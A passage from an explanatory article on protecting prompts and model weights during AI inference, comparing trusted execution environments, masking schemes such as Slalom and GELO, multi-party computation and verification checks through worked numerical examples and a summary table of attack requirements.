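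Despite all this, Gloria Z is optimistic because companies already have a commercial reason to make private AI services verifiable, and inspectors could reuse much of that work. Gloria Z also admits that the plan has a weakness, since a company gains little by making its product resist a determined government. The market will probably produce TEEs secure enough for hospitals long before it produces any secure enough to verify treaties.

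### A prompt, a medical record and a model

The damage from a break depends heavily on what the TEE contains. A leaked request for a cake recipe hardly matters, and nobody would pay an insider to get it. A TEE is more than enough protection for most everyday prompts.

Unlike a stolen password, a medical record can't be replaced, and it can stay sensitive for decades. But each note is in the TEE only briefly, so if the hospital sends 100 notes a day, spread evenly, an attacker who controls the machine for one hour gets about four. That is terrible for those patients, but the hospital can still protect the others if it discovers the attack and stops sending notes.

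Company A can't limit the damage in this way. Its weights stay in memory while the service runs, so an attacker with one hour of access could take the entire model. Gloria Z describes a model as a collection of numbers that anyone can trivially copy or carry across a border. A copy is worth as much to a competitor or a hostile government as the original, and company A can't recall it. A thief could therefore afford to offer a technician a large bribe.

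Company A could slow the theft by limiting how fast data can leave the building. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte per weight. Copying it takes about 53 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, but 3.7 days at 10 megabits per second, which would give company A more time to notice. The limit works against an intruder who has to send the model out over the network, but not against company B, which owns the cables and can carry a disk out of the door.

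Ethereum IPTF considers a TEE on its own acceptable only for pilots or low-value operations. That seems too strict for a hospital that would otherwise send its notes in readable form, but about right for protecting the weights of a leading model.

### "Not even we can see your data"

Companies advertise confidential computing as protection from the companies themselves, as Google does with Private AI Compute. Critics say these promises overstate what the technology can do.

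Some critics of confidential computing have worked closely with it. Glaze says that many people misunderstand the claim that it removes the host from the trust boundary, and that customers do have to trust their host. Sardar's list of what customers still trust a public cloud provider to do includes keeping the service available and giving the machine's true identity and location. In most cases, they also have to trust any start-up software whose source code is closed. The Ritual employee's essay reports that Microsoft's documentation calls part of its TDX attestation process "opaque to the user". Ethereum IPTF concludes that any claim of privacy for a public-facing service rests on trust in the institution unless the design adds other safeguards, such as several independent operators.

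Vendors can fairly reply, as Anjuna does about attested TLS, that a flaw in one part doesn't mean the whole technology is broken. An employee at a well-run provider also can't open a customer's notes as easily as a file on an ordinary server, and the promise would be fair if it meant only that.

But "can't" suggests that the company would fail even if it tried, and researchers have repeatedly shown that such attempts can succeed. A more accurate promise would be that nobody at the company can read the data without deliberately attacking the company's own machines. The hospital could then decide whether it trusts company B not to do that. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, similarly advises users to stay cautious and adopt the technology only when the expected security benefits exceed the costs. It also wants providers to let customers attest the entire trusted computing base, so that customers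 would have less to take on trust.

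## Combining hardware and cryptography

Since no single technique protects the hospital from everyone, researchers have tried combining them. Some designs use cryptography so that a slow TEE can offload work to a fast, untrusted processor. Others add a second barrier, without which the notes are exposed if somebody breaks the chip. Several designs seem to have this second barrier but lack it.

### Slalom

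*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) split the computation between Intel's SGX and an ordinary GPU in the same machine. At the time, GPUs had no TEE of their own, and SGX could protect only about 128 megabytes. The non-linear functions, which made up about 1.5% of the computation for one image classifier, ran inside SGX, while the GPU did the matrix multiplications on disguised numbers.

Suppose arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, the weights are *W* = [[2, 3], [4, 1]], and the secret input is *x* = (7, 5).

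1. Before the request arrives, the TEE picks a random mask *r* = (613, 208) and computes *Wr* = (850, 660).
2. When the request arrives, the TEE sends *x* + *r* = (620, 213) to the GPU.
3. The GPU returns *W*(*x* + *r*) = (879, 693).
4. The TEE subtracts (850, 660) and gets *Wx* = (29, 33).

The GPU sees only 620 and 213, which fit any other input just as well. To catch wrong answers, the TEE uses a form of Freivalds' check with a secret vector, say (3, 8). It multiplies this vector by the weights in advance, which gives (38, 17). Two sums must then agree:

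3 × 29 + 8 × 33 = 351

38 × 7 + 17 × 5 = 351

If the GPU had returned 34 in place of 33, the first sum would have been 359.

The combination ran 4 to 11 times faster than SGX alone, though an unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster. Slalom gets part of its speedup over SGX by computing *Wr* during quiet periods, which are rare in a busy service. Computing *Wr* takes as much arithmetic as the multiplication it replaces, and the TEE can use each mask only once.

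An attacker who breaks the TEE gets the notes, the masks and the check vector it holds, so Slalom doesn't add a second barrier. Slalom also leaves the weights readable on the GPU, so company A would have to accept that company B could copy them.

GPUs with their own TEEs lose so little speed that they have removed much of the need for Slalom's method. The method is still useful where the GPUs have no TEE, or where the hospital would rather not trust Nvidia. But it leaves the hospital dependent on the main processor's TEE, which researchers have broken far more often than Nvidia's.

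### Cheaper disguises

Fresh masks require a lot of computation, so later designs use shortcuts. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that keeps the prompt and reply in a confidential virtual machine and leaves the weights on the provider's ordinary GPU. At the start, the virtual machine sends the GPU some public base vectors and stores their products with the weights. It then makes each new mask by combining the base vectors with secret random multipliers, and removes the mask by combining the stored products with the same multipliers.

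The published formula seems to leave a gap. Suppose that the only base vector is (1, 2), the secret input is (7, 3) and the multiplier is 50. The mask is (50, 100), so the GPU receives (57, 103). The provider can double the first number and subtract the second:

2 × 57 − 103 = 11

The unmasked input gives the same result, 2 × 7 − 3 = 11, and so would every other multiplier. To stop customers from working out the weights, the design uses fewer base vectors than there are numbers to hide, so masking always leaves some such combination unchanged. Huang and colleagues report that masking reduced the share of tokens that attackers could reconstruct from over 97.5% to 1.34%. That is evidence that masking protects against the attacks they tried, but an attack designed around the public base might do better. *Maverick* reports a similar leak in another successor to Slalom.

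*Maverick* avoids the leak by drawing on far more public vectors than there are numbers to hide. For an input of 4,096 numbers, it combines 157 vectors chosen at random from 32,768. Its security depends on the assumption that such combinations look random, which is called learning parity with noise and is related to LWE. The customer's computer can do the masking, or a GPU with a TEE can do it and pass most of the work to an untrusted GPU. In a test of the GPU arrangement with Qwen2.5-72B, the trusted side spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each generated token, excluding the time to prepare masks.

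*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* does without masks. It is for clusters with a few confidential GPUs and many ordinary ones. The trusted GPU blends the hidden values of all the tokens in a batch, using a secret matrix that it never uses again. If two tokens have the values 3 and 5 and the matrix is [[1, 2], [1, 3]], the ordinary GPU receives

1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13 and 1 × 3 + 3 × 5 = 18

It multiplies both by a weight of 5 and returns 65 and 90. The trusted GPU then undoes the blend:

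3 × 65 − 2 × 90 = 15 and 90 − 65 = 25

These are the right products, 5 × 3 and 5 × 5.

GELO gives up the guarantee that the data the GPU receives could have come from any input. The user has to trust instead that nobody can separate the blend the way one might separate voices in a recording. The attacks tested in the paper, including a neural network trained for the purpose, failed against the stronger settings. But blending still preserves some information. A rotation, the fastest kind of matrix to undo, leaves the sum of squares unchanged. For example, [[0.6, 0.8], [−0.8, 0.6]] turns 3 and 5 into 5.8 and 0.6, and the squares of both pairs add up to 34. In a real model, this reveals how the hidden numbers vary together, so GELO adds random rows to obscure the pattern.

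Blended data can also be vulnerable to guessing. In a real model, each token has thousands of hidden values, and the true rows are always some combination of the blended ones. If the hospital's note were a standard letter with one of ten diagnoses, an observer could in principle test which version fits, provided the batch was small and rounding errors didn't hide the match.

GELO offloads only the multiplications in the attention layers, and in a controlled test on Llama 2 7B it added 20 to 30% to their computing time. In a prototype that sent the data to a remote machine, the transfer took most of the time. GELO also assumes that the ordinary GPU returns correct results.

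Weaker disguises have often failed. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) breaks ArrowCloak, a scheme for disguising private weights on an untrusted GPU. Applying and removing a disguise can also take longer than the GPU work itself. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) measured one mask that took 1.0 millisecond to apply and 7.4 milliseconds to remove, for 0.24 milliseconds of GPU work. *SpliTEE* (2026) adds differentially private noise, which limits but does not eliminate the information about the prompt that leaks to the GPU.

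### Two servers for an open-weight model

The protocol by Gupta and colleagues relies on two servers that don't collude and needs no TEE. A simplified example shows why the servers don't have to do extra work when the weights are public. Suppose numbers wrap around at 1,000, the hospital splits 7 into the shares 613 and 394, and the weight is 5. The first server computes 613 × 5, which wraps around to 65, and the second computes 394 × 5, which wraps around to 970. The hospital adds the two results and gets 1,035, which wraps around to 35. Each server has done one ordinary multiplication on a number that looks random. A complete protocol also has to handle the non-linear functions.

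According to *Maverick*, a trusted party must set up the hospital's check on the answer, and that party must not collude with the server that does the computation. In the Slalom example, someone who knew that the secret vector was (3, 8) could return (37, 30) in place of (29, 33), and the sum would still be 351, so the wrong answer would pass the check. If company A set up the check and also ran one of the servers, the hospital would have to trust company A to report the right answer.

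*Maverick* needs only one server, and anyone can recompute its check data from the public weights, but the customer has to store much more data. To keep the prompt secret, the customer's computer also has to exchange messages with the server 257 times for each token of Qwen3-32B, so it needs to be close to the server.

### A check that depends on secrecy

A server that can't read its input can't distinguish a test from a real request. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) use this to turn any method that hides the prompt into a way to check the server's work, with almost no overhead. The hospital would insert three test tokens at random places in its note, arrange for the model to process them separately from the rest, and compare the model's scores for them with a table of correct scores.

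The scores identify a model precisely enough to detect a single step of further training, which produced a difference of at least 471 on the paper's scale. Honest runs with different batch sizes differed by at most about 11. A server guessing the positions of three test tokens among 100 real ones would succeed about once in 177,000 attempts.

Small amounts of cheating are harder to catch. A server that skipped half the tokens would pass the check about one time in eight, and would pass ten in a row about one time in a billion. If it skipped one token out of 103, it would pass 97% of the time. It could then spoil a random part of the summary, but it couldn't target a dosage because it can't read the note.

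Pal and colleagues found that their method, using SIGMA to hide the prompt, was about 15 times faster than the best proof system then available. FlashProve is now faster, even with a much larger model. Pal's method is still attractive to someone who already hides their prompts, since the check adds only a few tokens.

However, the check fails if secrecy is broken. If SIGMA's two servers pooled their shares, they could read the note, find the test tokens, answer those correctly and falsify everything else. SIGMA also guarantees secrecy only if the servers follow the protocol, but the check is meant to catch a server that doesn't. Finally, someone has to prepare the table honestly. Pal and colleagues suggest a trusted party, ideally one that publishes a zero-knowledge proof of the table.

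### Chips from different vendors

In *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues use TEEs to prepare part of the single-use material for MPC, so that the hospital doesn't have to trust one dealer with it. Their system, Otak, divides the data between two clouds. Each cloud has three TEEs from different vendors, which jointly prepare keys for the non-linear functions so that no single vendor's chips can reveal them. The TEEs never hold the customer's data.

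The hospital would have to believe that the two clouds don't collude and that no attacker has broken more than one vendor's chips. Both clouds would also have to follow the protocol, since Otak doesn't check the result. A prototype on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds cost between 5.4 and 385 times less to run than earlier two-server systems based on cryptography alone. The TEEs contained fewer than 1,300 lines of code, which makes the code much easier to inspect than a virtual machine with a GPU driver. But the tests used small networks for tasks such as recognising images, so they don't show what Otak would cost for a language model.

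A simpler arrangement would put each share of the hospital's note in its own TEE, one on an Intel server and one on an AMD server. To collude, each operator would first have to break the TEE on its own machine. Company B could then run both servers, so there would be no need to find a second operator. With an open-weight model and the protocol by Gupta and colleagues, this might take about twice the computation of ordinary inference, plus the overhead of the TEEs. This is only a possible design, and the figure is an estimate rather than a measurement.

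Using processors from two vendors would help most against outsiders, who would need two different attacks. It would help less against company B, which can open both servers, because TEE.fail worked on both vendors' processors. If both servers use Nvidia GPUs, both shares also pass through Nvidia's chips in readable form, so one flaw in those chips could expose the note. To avoid this, company B would need AI chips from two makers as well.

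### A TEE with a zero-knowledge proof

Running the prover inside a TEE would hide the notes, which a proof alone can't do. If someone broke the chip's security, they could read the notes but still couldn't forge a summary that passed the check.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of this combination for a large language model. A TEE could add more than its usual few per cent to FlashProve's already long running time, because FlashProve copies the weights onto the GPU in pieces and confidential mode slows such transfers. The notes would also spend longer inside the TEE.

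For open-weight models, the hospital could check the computation directly. In the mode of *Maverick* that doesn't hide the prompt, the server sends the results of every matrix multiplication, and the customer's computer verifies them and repeats the steps in between. A laptop received and checked 7 to 15 tokens per second from Llama 4 Maverick, the model FlashProve used. With Qwen3-32B, the server sends 13.8 megabytes per token, so a 130-token summary would require about 1.8 gigabytes. Placing that server in a TEE would hide the notes from company B with far less overhead than generating proofs.

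### When two layers are stronger than one

A second layer helps if an attacker has to defeat both layers to reach the same goal. The table shows what an attacker would need to defeat each design, assuming its cryptography is sound.

| Design | What would expose the notes | What would let a wrong answer through | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | A broken TEE | A broken TEE | Measured on image classifiers |
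| GELO | A broken TEE, or a way to separate the blend | A dishonest GPU | Partly measured on Llama 2 7B |
| Gupta and colleagues | Collusion between the servers | Collusion between a server and the party that set up the check | Measured on language models |
| Pal and colleagues, with MPC | Collusion between the servers | The same collusion, a false table, or luck | Measured on Llama 2 7B |
| Otak | Collusion between the clouds, or one cloud and two vendors' broken chips | Either cloud | Prototype for small networks |
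| Shares in two vendors' TEEs | Two broken TEEs, or one flaw common to both | Depends on the protocol | Proposal |
| TEE with a ZK proof | A broken TEE | A flaw in the checking program | Proposal |

Only Otak and the arrangement with shares in two TEEs keep the notes secret after an attacker breaks one vendor's chips. The protocol by Gupta and colleagues doesn't depend on a TEE. With a proof, the hospital still has only one protection for its notes and one check on its answer, but a single failure no longer defeats both. GELO provides slightly weaker secrecy than a TEE alone, because an attacker can either break the chip or separate the blend.

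Security also depends on whether the software checking the evidence requires one kind or both. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, defines a general checking step that can take either a cryptographic proof or a TEE's attestation. If the hospital's software accepted either one, an attacker could forge whichever was easier, instead of having to forge both.

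Two checks can also depend on the same key. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, run a model inside a TEE and add attestations that let each party verify what happened to its data. These attestations help against a dishonest operator, but they all depend on the chip maker's attestation key, so anyone who stole that key could forge them all.

A relay placed in front of a TEE can help hide who sent a prompt. OpenGradient's *Private inference* describes the company's own service, which sends each request through a relay and then a TEE. The relay receives the customer's internet address but can't read the prompt. The TEE reads the prompt without receiving the address, then forwards the prompt to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The company says that nobody can link a customer to a prompt unless the operators of the relay and the TEE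 share data. This would do little to protect a medical note, because the model provider still receives the text, which may name both the patient and the hospital.
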